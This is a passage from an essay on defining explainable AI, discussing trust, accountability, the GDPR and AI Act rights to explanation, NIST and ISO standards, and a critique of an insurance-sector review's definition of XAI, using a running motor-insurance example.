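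Defenders of trust can reasonably reply that they never meant just any kind of trust. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, defend the phrase "explainability fosters trust" by connecting trust with justification. Roughly, the better someone's grounds for thinking an AI trustworthy, the less they need to monitor it. On this view, the trust a false explanation produces does not count in its favour. If warranted distrust is also a goal, as it is for Jacovi and colleagues, then revealing the unwelcome truth about the postcode counts as a success too.

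Warranted trust is a sensible purpose for explanations and often the best standard for judging them, but it makes a poor definition of explainable AI. The underwriter could have warranted trust in a model she knows nothing about, because it has been right for ten years. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust and compare it to trusting a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Explanations also have uses that don't involve trust. A developer may use one to find a bug, and a medical researcher may use one to get ideas about the causes of a disease, without either of them needing to rely on the model's predictions.

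People may need trust most where explanation fails, so trust may sometimes be a substitute for an explanation rather than a result of one. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explaining as a search for a path through a network of knowledge. In this model, an explanation can fail even if the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and wants to help, and the paper concludes that people may always need some trust in AI. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions.

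A thermometer is defined as an instrument that measures temperature. Doctors use it to decide on treatment, and one that led to bad treatment would be a bad thermometer for their purposes, but those purposes aren't part of the definition. Similarly, a definition of explainable AI can require that explanations be accurate and help an audience understand something, while the purpose can be stated in the rule or contract that uses the definition. An insurer that wants its underwriters to rely on the model correctly should then count their right and wrong decisions, with and without explanations, instead of asking them how much they trust the model.

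A customer who needs insurance to drive has no real choice about relying on a model if every insurer uses a similar one. An explanation must therefore serve a different purpose for her. It may still matter because it lets her challenge the price or find out who is responsible for it.

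## Accountability in moral argument and in law

When a motor insurer refuses to cover a customer, she wants to know why, whether the insurer made a mistake, and who will correct it. She may not care whether she trusts the insurer's model. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Several philosophers argue that AI has to be explainable because of this duty, and European law gives people a right to some explanations for much the same reason.

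### Who owes an explanation to whom

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) proposed five principles for AI. Four come from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The fifth, explicability, combines intelligibility (people can find out how a system works) with accountability (people can find out who is responsible for the way it works). It supports the other four. For example, people need to know something about how a pricing model works to tell whether it is just, and they need to know whom to ask before they can do much about an unjust one. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) quotes the *AI4People* argument from autonomy, that people deciding whether to delegate to an AI need "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us".

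In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2020) starts from Aristotle's view that a person is responsible for an action only if she controls it and knows what she is doing. An underwriter who passes on a model's refusal without understanding it may not meet the knowledge condition. Coeckelbergh adds that responsibility also involves the person affected by the action, who can demand reasons for it. The model can't give the customer those reasons, so the people who use it have to understand it well enough to justify its decisions.

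Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask what kind of explanation would make this possible. They focus on cases where the person and the system disagree. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant whom the underwriter would have accepted. If she sees only the recommendation, she can't tell whether the model has detected something she missed or is wrong, and it seems unfair to hold her responsible for guessing wrong. If she also learns that the recommendation rests on two claims from last year, she can look them up and decide whether they matter. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations that give reasons, as people do when they explain their own actions.

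Feature attributions may not always be reasons of this kind. The earlier jolt-counter model subtracted £300 for rough roads, but this only corrected another reading, so an underwriter would be wrong to treat it as a reason to favour people on rough roads.

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) treat explainable AI as part of a moral duty, because a right has no effect unless somebody has the duty to respect it. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that a duty binds people only if both sides are under the same authority. One person can invoke French law against another only if it applies to both of them. Similarly, a loan applicant who demands fair treatment from a bank clerk has to accept that the clerk could demand the same if they swapped places.

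An AI system can't swap places with an applicant, so it can't be a party to such a duty. The clerk can, but Brand and Nannini argue that she stops acting as a party when she endorses an opaque recommendation. Her only reason is then the recommendation itself, which makes her an instrument of the system. Explanations have moral value because they give her reasons that she can adopt or reject and then share with the applicant. Brand and Nannini add that this works only if the explanations are truthful, and that researchers still dispute whether post hoc methods produce truthful explanations.

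Brand connects the same idea to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. He argues that explanations let people justify what they do, that being able to justify it makes them responsible, and that this responsibility gives them control. He calls XAI a necessary input to this kind of control.

"Necessary" seems too strong. An underwriter can have good reason to rely on an opaque model with a long record of success, and she can still overrule it based on her own reading of the file. Robbins mentions automated driving, where a person may not have time to intervene, so control has to consist of something else. He cites a proposal that a system should respond to human values and that people should be able to trace its outcomes to somebody responsible.

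A good record may justify the insurer in using the model, but it does not show the customer why the model's output went against her. Robbins imagines a nurse who asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient and is told that leaving it there must have been right, because the surgeon is the best in the world.

Coeckelbergh and Robbins also disagree about who needs the explanation. Coeckelbergh thinks it is ultimately the person affected, while Robbins thinks it is the person using the system, because the purpose is to keep that person in control. Robbins points out that a loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio was too high can't judge whether that justifies a refusal, while a loan officer can. This is true of many technical factors, but an applicant can often spot errors that no expert would notice, such as a claim on her record that she never made. Robbins accepts that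 she should sometimes receive an explanation for other purposes, including contesting a mistake.

### Why a cause is not a justification

A causal account describes what made the model return "refuse" for this applicant, while a justification gives reasons that make it right, or at least permissible, to refuse her. Robbins illustrates the difference with a chess player who moves a piece because he likes how the board looks afterwards and, by luck, makes the best move available. His liking for the look of the board explains the move but doesn't justify it, and the reasons that do justify it played no part in his choice.

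Suppose the insurer refuses anyone whose expected claims are above £3,000 a year, and its model puts an applicant at £3,400. There are four possibilities:

| | The insurer can show what produced the refusal | The insurer can't show this |
|---|---|---|
| There is a good reason to refuse her | A readable model added £1,500 for two drink-driving convictions | A neural network refused her for unknown reasons, but she has two such convictions and the insurer's published terms exclude them |
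| There is no good reason to refuse her | Tests show that the model added £1,500 for her nationality | A neural network refused her for unknown reasons, and nothing on her record counts against her |

A decision can have a causal explanation without a justification, or a justification without a causal explanation. If an applicant is refused because of her nationality, that accurately explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. When an opaque network refuses an applicant with convictions, the refusal is justified because the terms exclude her, even though there is no causal account of how the network reached it.

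Although the refusal was justified, the opaque network may have based it on her nationality rather than her convictions. If so, it will also refuse people of the same nationality who have never broken the law. An auditor therefore needs to know what drives the network's outputs, even when each refusal looks defensible on its own.

Robbins uses "causal explanation" more narrowly, to mean an account of the mechanism. When Google's software labelled two black people as gorillas, nobody would have been satisfied to hear that features of the image correlated with training images of gorillas. He wants all the considerations that contributed to the particular result, and only those. But a list of considerations is still a causal account in the sense used here, because it reports what the system responded to. Somebody then has to judge whether the system should have responded to those considerations.

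Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, mention the criticism that post hoc explanation algorithms merely provide rationalisations. A rationalisation is a justification that somebody passes off as a causal account. If the insurer told the applicant that it had refused her because of her convictions, when the network had reacted to her nationality, the explanation would be false even if everything it said about her record were true. A second quote would expose the false reason in case D, but this one is harder to detect, because somebody would have to compare two altered applications, one without the convictions and one with only her nationality changed.

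### Robbins's objection

Robbins agrees that some decisions need an explanation but denies that this has anything special to do with AI. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. The difference is the harm that hitting does, and it doesn't follow that all children must be explicable. He argues that the demand for an explanation should likewise apply to decisions such as refusing a loan, whoever or whatever makes them.

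He worries that a general principle would rule out useful systems. Banks use machine learning to spot suspicious card payments, and if the system is wrong, the customer only has to confirm that she made the payment. Software that listens to emergency calls detects cardiac arrests about 30 seconds faster than human operators and more accurately (93% compared with 73%). Switching it off because it can't give reasons would be perverse.

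Robbins also says that the emergency software can't cause harm, since any cardiac arrest it misses would have been missed without it. This is doubtful. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one, and they could then miss cases they would have caught alone. He also admits that it would be very difficult to establish that any system is harmless. But his main point still holds, because the software could be worth using even if it occasionally did harm.

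His other argument is a dilemma that he compares to Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*. An explanation lets people accept or reject a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If a lender knows that income and debt are acceptable and height and skin colour are not, it could write the acceptable ones into an ordinary program. Robbins concludes that machine learning is unnecessary for any decision that needs an explanation, and he would not allow it there. He accepts that explanations can suggest new considerations. If a diagnostic system relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease, but doctors or ordinary software could then use the result.

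The dilemma leaves out the difference between knowing which considerations are acceptable and knowing how much each should count. The insurer may be sure that age, mileage and past claims are acceptable grounds for setting a price, without knowing whether a claim last year should add £60 or £180. Machine learning can estimate the amount from past policies. Recognising a forbidden consideration in an explanation is also easier than listing every useful one beforehand.

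Robbins also contrasts hand-written rules with opaque learned models and allows for little between them. The short tree in case A can be learned from claims data, and a customer can still read it. Requiring an explanation for refusals gives the insurer a reason to prefer such a tree, but no reason to give up machine learning.

Other critics object to the requirement because they think accuracy matters more. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews their arguments. The bioethicist Alex London, for example, argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that insisting on explainable but less accurate systems would harm patients whose illnesses go undiagnosed. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the distribution of a system's outcomes without explaining the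 system. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, arguing that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract.

Buijsman replies that a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86% of the time, but people with its help scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of those who worked alone, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates. Those who used an AI with 85% accuracy did worse than those whose AI had 75% accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

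These results show that a more accurate model doesn't always produce better decisions, but not that explanations would have helped. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations generally added little to a plain statement of the AI's confidence. Buijsman acknowledges that current explanations fall short of what he wants.

He also collects arguments that don't depend on outcomes. For example, people need explanations to speak up for themselves and to see that those with power over them exercise it legitimately. A customer who learns that the insurer counts only claims from the last three years can object if it counted a four-year-old claim, or plan when to apply again. Statistics on the insurer's overall accuracy would not help her do either.

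Buijsman's conclusion is closer to Robbins's than this might suggest. For Buijsman, somebody must be able to explain the decision, but an opaque system may still support it if people do more than check its outputs. The insurer could use an opaque model to pick out application forms that may contain mistakes, and have an underwriter check the documents and decide by written criteria. She could then explain a refusal without mentioning the model. But this explanation would not cover why she examined this customer's form more closely than other people's. If the model mostly picked out people of one nationality, the written criteria would hide the problem.

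Robbins is right that the need for an explanation arises from the decision. But the insurer has to choose a system before using it to make decisions. If it expects to refuse people and owes them reasons, it needs a system that lets it give those reasons. In practice, then, the requirement to explain decisions is also a requirement on the system the insurer chooses.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions in a few cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. The person can then give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

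The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR's introductory recitals, which are not binding. In 2016, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR created no right to an explanation of individual decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of its result.

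The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weighting. This information suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that had to enforce her rights saw clear signs that the information did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

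That court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. His list included the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

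The Court of Justice first compared how different language versions express "meaningful". The Dutch word means "useful" and the Romanian one "relevant", while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated these senses as complementary. It then reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for them. A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly.

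Disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because the court said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. It also said that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. An insurer that published its network's code and weights, as in case C, would therefore not have met its duty to the customer. In a passage on profiling, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the kind of counterfactual explanation that Molnar prefers, such as "without last year's claim, we would have accepted you".

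Such a statement helps a customer contest a refusal, where her record is usually what matters. It may mislead her as advice on getting a better price, as in the jolt counter example.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The court said that if the score sent to CK differed from the real profiling, the agency would have to explain the difference. A fluent but false reason, as in case D, would not satisfy this requirement, however well the customer understood it. But the explanation doesn't have to show that the principles were good. An insurer that truthfully admitted to basing its price on nationality would have explained its decision, and would also have given the customer grounds for a complaint. The GDPR thus requires the company to explain what happened and lets the person dispute whether it was right.

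CK noticed a problem because she had been refused despite a good score. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would have been much harder for her to detect. The Vienna court had feared that companies could give incorrect information if nobody could verify it, but the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. A company that claims information is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access when trade secrets were at stake.

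So there are two audiences, as in case E. The customer gets a short account that she can follow, while an authority may see the details needed to check it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

The right applies only to solely automated decisions, so an insurer might hope to avoid it by having an underwriter approve every refusal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in an earlier case, decided in 2023 and concerning the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. So an insurer that buys a score and nearly always follows it can't treat the score as background information.

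In the United States, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that refuses an applicant to state the specific principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Lenders usually comply by sending a list of generally no more than four reasons, such as balances that are too high compared with credit limits. The requirement attaches to the refusal, whether a person or a program made it, which is where Robbins would put it.

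### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right that also applies to decisions. Article 86 concerns the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and credit. A person can demand an explanation if an organisation relies on the output of such a system for a decision that significantly affects her, and she believes that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

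Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation, not the company that built it. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it covers only some kinds of insurance. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not for motor insurance, so the customer in the running example would have to rely on the GDPR.

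The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's original text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set that date for most of the Act. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, and the amended version of *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and it is not among the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments.

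Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An organisation could argue that the right therefore applies to no systems until December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 itself refers to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators postponed other provisions by name but not this one. Both readings are consistent with the dates. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns against assuming that the amendments extended every deadline. An organisation takes less risk if it prepares explanations now.

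### NIST and ISO/IEC

Technical standards describe what an explainable system is like, and mostly leave it to others to say who is owed an explanation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, as report IR 8312. Its principles are:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
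- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers intended it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The principle of explanation sets no standard of quality, so the false reason in case D would satisfy it, but would fail the principle of explanation accuracy. Separating the two principles lets an evaluator say exactly what is wrong with a system, though meeting the first alone is not enough reason to call a system explainable. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong decision.

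The principle of knowledge limits fits oddly in the list. Telling people about a system's limits belongs in an explanation, but staying within them is a matter of reliability. An insurer's model that declines to price vintage cars because it has seen too few of them is safer as a result, but no easier to understand. A short decision tree that priced every vintage car confidently but inaccurately would break the principle, even though any customer could read it.

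ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that this is meant to answer "why?" without arguing that the course of action was the best one. The standard thus separates a causal account from a justification. It defines accountability in another entry, as being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. A later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), matches methods of explanation to the objectives of different stakeholders.

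The ISO/IEC definition is less specific about the audience, because "humans" could mean the insurer's customers or its engineers. It also requires the system to express the factors, so a short tree poses the same difficulty as it does for the definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. It doesn't explicitly require the factors expressed to be the ones that really influenced the result, although this is the natural reading.

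| Text | What the explanation covers | For whom | Accuracy | Justification of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The person concerned | Required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person | Not stated | Not stated |
| NIST IR 8312 | Outputs or processes | Intended recipients | Required by a separate principle | Not required |
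| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors behind the results | Humans | Implied | Expressly left out |

### Whether accountability belongs in the definition

Accountability can exist without explainability. An insurer could use a neural network that nobody understands, name a director who answers for it, pay compensation for every wrongful refusal, and have an underwriter make a new decision in each disputed case. A refused customer might still object that she never learned why, but the insurer would have answered for the refusal and borne its consequences.

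Explainability can also exist without accountability. If the insurer printed its three-question tree on every letter but ignored all complaints, customers would still understand why they had to pay £800. If the definition required accountability, the tree would become explainable when the insurer opened a complaints office, even though neither the tree nor the customers' understanding of it had changed.

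Floridi and colleagues' principle, which pairs intelligibility with accountability, therefore works better as a demand on organisations than as a definition. The people affected by a system need both to understand it and to have somebody responsible for it, so it is reasonable for a code of ethics to require both. But as with trust, a definition that merged the two would make it impossible to investigate whether explanations help people hold companies to account.

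Accountability helps fill in the variables that the relational definition by Chazette and colleagues leaves open. For automated decisions, the GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it, sets the aspect as the procedure and principles applied to the person's data, the addressee as that person, and the context as a situation in which she may want to contest the result. It also requires the explanation to be true. Another law could make an auditor the addressee and require far more detail without changing what "explainable" means.

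Explainability is a property of a system, while accountability is a duty of the company that uses it. Legislators can require explainable systems because companies owe people answers, just as they can require working brakes because drivers have a duty to brake. If nobody at an insurer will answer for a refusal, the insurer is at fault, even if its model is a decision tree that any customer can read.

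## The insurance review and its definition

For one kind of decision, the GDPR settles what a company must explain and to whom. An industry might settle the same questions for its own work. Owens and colleagues (2022) tried this for insurers in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Insurance*. They reviewed two decades of research on AI in insurance, found no consistent definition of XAI in it, and proposed one.

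### How the review worked

Owens and colleagues searched Business Source Complete, EconLit, the ACM Digital Library, Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore, which together cover business and computer science. They looked for "insurance" or "insurer" combined with any of 20 terms for AI. One was "explainable artificial intelligence", and the others were broader or named a technique, such as "big data", "neural network" and "fuzzy logic". Articles had to be peer-reviewed, in English, available in full and published between 2000 and 2021.

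After removing duplicates, the insurance review screened 419 articles and kept 66. The bibliographies of those 66 led to another 37, for a total of 103 (77 journal articles and 26 conference papers). The review excluded industry reports because they often don't describe their methods, and it omitted 18 works used in an earlier review of AI in insurance because they couldn't be obtained. It is therefore better evidence about what researchers publish than about what insurers do.

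The review sorted its 103 articles by stage of the insurance value chain, the activities that run from marketing a policy to paying claims and investing the company's money. Underwriting and pricing accounted for 41 articles and claims management for 34, most of them about fraud. Nearly half of all the articles concerned motor insurance. The most common techniques were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models (23%), and neural networks (20%).

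Owens and colleagues also assigned each article to one of five families of XAI method, which they took from a medical review by Payrovnaziri and others. The numbers below are totals from their list of articles.

| Family | Articles | Idea | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge distillation and rule extraction | 36 | Turn a large model into a small one, or draw rules from a model or data | Rules linking claims and premium changes to customers' switching insurer |
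| Feature interaction and importance | 29 | Find out which inputs matter and how they combine | Isolating the factors that contribute to fraud |
| Dimensionality reduction | 17 | Work with fewer inputs | Keeping the five most relevant facts about someone's driving |
| Intrinsically interpretable models | 12 | Use a model that people can read | Sorting drivers into groups by how they drive |
| Attention mechanism | 9 | Give more weight to the most relevant parts of the data | Weighting the signs of a suspicious claim |

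### Knowledge distillation and rule extraction

Suppose the motor insurer has a neural network that nobody can interpret. To distil it, the insurer runs the network on 100,000 past customers, records the prices, and trains a short decision tree to reproduce them. The tree learns from the network's prices, not from actual claims, so it is a model of the network. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "drivers under 25 with a recent claim pay about £800".

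Rule extraction can also start from data. An algorithm might find that 30% of customers switched insurer when their premium rose after a claim, compared with 10% of other customers. This rule describes the insurer's customers rather than explaining a model.

If the insurer replaces the network with the distilled tree, the tree's rules set the prices, so they are faithful, but the prices may be less accurate. If the insurer keeps the network and shows customers the tree, the prices are as accurate as before, but the rules only approximate how the network sets them. A tree that comes within £20 of the network's price for 90 customers out of 100 could be badly misleading for the other ten.

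The tree also has to be small. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites research suggesting that people can understand no more than about seven rules. A distilled model with 200 rules would be smaller than the network but still too big for anyone to understand.

In their abstract, Owens and colleagues call this family "simplification methods" and identify it as the main XAI technique in insurance. But many of the 36 articles don't seem to simplify anything. One averages the predictions of many regression trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, which makes the result harder to read than a single tree. Another combines a neural network with a second kind of classifier because the two together are more accurate than either alone, and a third compares four neural networks for automated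 underwriting.

The other families have similar problems. The review classifies an article on fraud detection as dimensionality reduction because the article uses principal component analysis, which blends the original inputs into new ones. The article uses it to make the 100 trees in an ensemble differ more from each other, which improves accuracy but does not obviously help a reader understand the model. The review also classifies Shapley values inconsistently, placing one article that uses them under intrinsically interpretable models and another under feature importance, as a post hoc method. Owens and colleagues acknowledge that the families overlap.

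A more serious problem is that the review gave every one of the 103 articles one of the five codes, so it never recorded an insurance model as having no XAI method. Its conclusion that XAI methods are popular in insurance research therefore largely follows from the coding. Its finding that they are concentrated in claims, underwriting and pricing may only show where researchers use AI.

A later review, *AI revolution in insurance* (Bhattacharya, Castignani and colleagues, 2025), lists 36 academic papers on motor, health and property insurance, and mentions explainability in its entries for only three. Both reviews include a 2019 article on pricing by driving data, which sorts continuous measurements into bands. Owens and colleagues reasonably count the banding as XAI because it makes the model easier to interpret, while the later review lists it only as a technique for setting rates.

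Bhattacharya and colleagues also state, citing another author, that most AI systems in insurance remain black boxes. This can be true even if the research literature is full of explainable models, since insurers may not use what researchers publish. But it is a reason not to treat the 103 articles as representative of the industry, especially as Sheehan and Castignani co-authored both reviews.

### The definition

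Owens and colleagues define XAI as a "transfer of understanding" to the end-users of AI models. XAI does this by highlighting "key decision-pathways" in the model and letting people interpret it at various stages of its decision process. It also sets out how the model's inputs relate to its prediction, while "maintaining predictive accuracy" throughout. Owens and colleagues offer the definition only for insurance and financial services and don't expect it to suit most other industries.

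The review defines explainable AI as an activity, so its definition doesn't directly establish when a system is explainable. A supervisor would have to ask whether the end-users had gained understanding. This test is demanding in one way, because an explanation that nobody followed would fail it. The published network in case C fails, and so does the specialists' report in case E if the end-user is a customer.

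The definition is more specific than most general ones about what people should understand. Saeed and Omlin, for example, ask only for "insights", while Owens and colleagues want the end-user to learn how inputs relate to predictions. Owens and colleagues don't mention faithfulness, but a person can hardly explain that relationship by misdescribing it, so the false reason in case D probably doesn't meet their definition.

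The requirement about stages is hard to apply to feature attributions. In the short tree of case A, each question is a stage that a customer can inspect. The feature attributions in case B (plus £140 for age, plus £90 for postcode) relate the inputs to the price but show no pathway or intermediate stages. Read strictly, the definition excludes them, although the review counts SHAP as an XAI method. A looser reading would let "stages" include steps around the model, such as an underwriter's check of a proposed refusal. That would suit the way insurers work, but the wording refers to the model's own decision process.

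### How much of it comes from insurance

Owens and colleagues say that the systematic review informed their definition, but the 103 articles probably contributed little to the wording. Only two of the titles mention explainable AI or explanations, and many of the articles appeared before "explainable AI" became a common term. The search was for AI in insurance, so most of the articles had no need to define XAI.

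The definitions the review discusses come from general writing on XAI. One describes explainability as an interpretable approximation of a complex model, and another describes XAI as the process of making AI understandable to humans. Owens and colleagues trace all of them to a 1996 book that treats explanation as assigning causal responsibility. They then accept all the definitions they cite, add their findings about insurance, and state their own definition. They don't show which article or finding led to which phrase in it.

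The articles may still have influenced some of the wording. "Decision-pathways" fits the rules and trees in the largest family, and the concern with accuracy fits researchers' usual practice of comparing models by how well they predict. But the definition doesn't mention premiums, claims, risk or policyholders. A hospital could adopt it without changing a word, so it is an insurance definition mainly because of its stated scope.

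The insurance review reasonably argues for a sector definition on the grounds that what counts as explainable depends on the domain. Its definition would reflect that argument better if it specified which pathways are "key" in insurance. For a motor quote, these might be the pathways that involve information the customer can correct, such as a record of a claim she never made, and those that might hide unlawful discrimination.

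### Trust, transparency and moral values

The abstract presents XAI as a way to ensure that "trust, transparency and moral values" are part of an AI system's surroundings. The definition includes only transparency, and only in a limited sense. End-users must be able to see something of how the model reaches its predictions, but the insurer doesn't have to publish the model.

The definition leaves out moral values. If an insurer's model raised prices because of nationality, it could still satisfy the definition, as long as the insurer clearly showed its underwriters how the model did this. The definition is better for leaving out both moral values and trust, because an honest account of this model still counts as XAI.

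Owens and colleagues are less consistent about trust. They reject the idea that explainability is simply a matter of improving trust, but elsewhere assert that better explanations directly affect trust between insurers and the people they deal with. They cite studies of recommendation software and information security in which explanations improved users' assessment of a system's trustworthiness. They suggest this matters most at the start, when users have no experience of the system. They also ask whether too much explanation could reverse the effect, and note that some people trust more readily than others.

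Owens and colleagues complain that earlier XAI research had not considered trust in much detail, but this overlooks work such as the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The review's coding adds no evidence about trust, because it didn't record whether anyone understood or trusted the models in the 103 articles. Owens and colleagues accept that the relationship needs more research.

### Whether preserved accuracy belongs in the definition

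Whether an insurer has maintained accuracy depends on what its model is compared with. Suppose its neural network's estimates of claim costs are off by £40 on average, and a readable tree's are off by £45. Replacing the network with the tree lowers accuracy, so the change doesn't count as XAI under the definition, even though customers can then see how the insurer sets their prices. A competitor that has always used the same tree has lost no accuracy, so its tree may count.

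Post hoc methods always satisfy the accuracy clause because they do not change the model. The insurer could attach a poor explanation to the network, and the network's predictions would be as accurate as before. The clause therefore favours post hoc explanations over simple models, which is odd in a review that treats intrinsically interpretable models as one of the five families.

The clause also makes XAI preserve accuracy by definition, so nobody could ask how much accuracy is lost by using it. Supervisors have to deal with that question. In its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which advises national supervisors, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, accepts that accuracy and explainability often conflict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may have to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms manage the risks.

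Insurers have good reason to care about a model's accuracy. A company whose readable model underestimates risk will charge too little, and in a bad year it might not be able to pay its customers' claims. But this is a reason for a supervisor to require accuracy as well as explainability, not a reason to include accuracy in the definition of explainability.

### End-users, policyholders and supervisors

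"End-users" could mean the insurer's staff, its customers or both. Owens and colleagues elsewhere express concern about insurance consumers affected by AI decisions, so they probably meant to include policyholders. In ordinary speech, though, the user of a fraud-detection system is the claims handler, not the claimant whose file it flags, who may not know the system exists.

A claims handler and a claimant need different explanations. The handler should know exactly which features of the claim looked suspicious. The claimant needs enough detail to correct a mistake, but giving every claimant the full list would teach fraudsters what to avoid. A regulator isn't an end-user in any normal sense, although Owens and colleagues hope that XAI will help regulators check whether companies process data fairly.

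EIOPA deals with this by naming the audiences. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive explanation of how the whole system works. A customer who asks should get a plain-language explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects her. Where relevant, insurers should also tell brokers and other intermediaries when a decision is based on an AI system, so that they can meet their legal duties to customers.

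The Opinion covers insurance systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, including those that price motor insurance. It sets no new requirements and does not define explainability, but under it insurers should be able to explain outcomes "meaningfully". How much they must do depends on what is at stake, and one criterion is whether the insurance is compulsory. Most drivers have to buy motor insurance, so the standard for a model that sets their premiums should be fairly strict.

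An insurer can meet EIOPA's expectations by choosing an explainable algorithm, or by using a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model. It can also use LIME or SHAP, if it documents and addresses their limitations. If no suitable alternative to an opaque system exists, as may happen with systems that process images or text, the insurer can compensate with measures such as stronger human oversight. Supervisors may therefore accept a system that nobody can fully explain, without having to call it explainable.

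The Opinion also expects explanations to help find bias. It repeats the European Commission's example of a proxy, a permitted fact that stands in for a forbidden one. A motor insurer may charge more for a bigger engine, even if men on average drive more powerful cars. It may not set prices by body weight, which also tends to differ between men and women. An explanation that attributed £80 of a premium to the driver's weight would therefore be a reason to investigate, unlike one that attributed £80 to engine power. An insurer could use insurance knowledge of this kind to identify which decision pathways are key.

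The Opinion and the review also define AI differently. EIOPA follows the AI Act's definition and quotes Commission guidelines that appear to exclude established methods such as linear regression. Owens and colleagues count regression as AI, and 11 of their articles use it. Under the EIOPA definition, the insurer's simple formula, with its £2 per unit of horsepower, might be perfectly explainable without being AI. EIOPA points out that insurers must manage the risks of their mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

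### What banking and insurance supervisors mean by explainability

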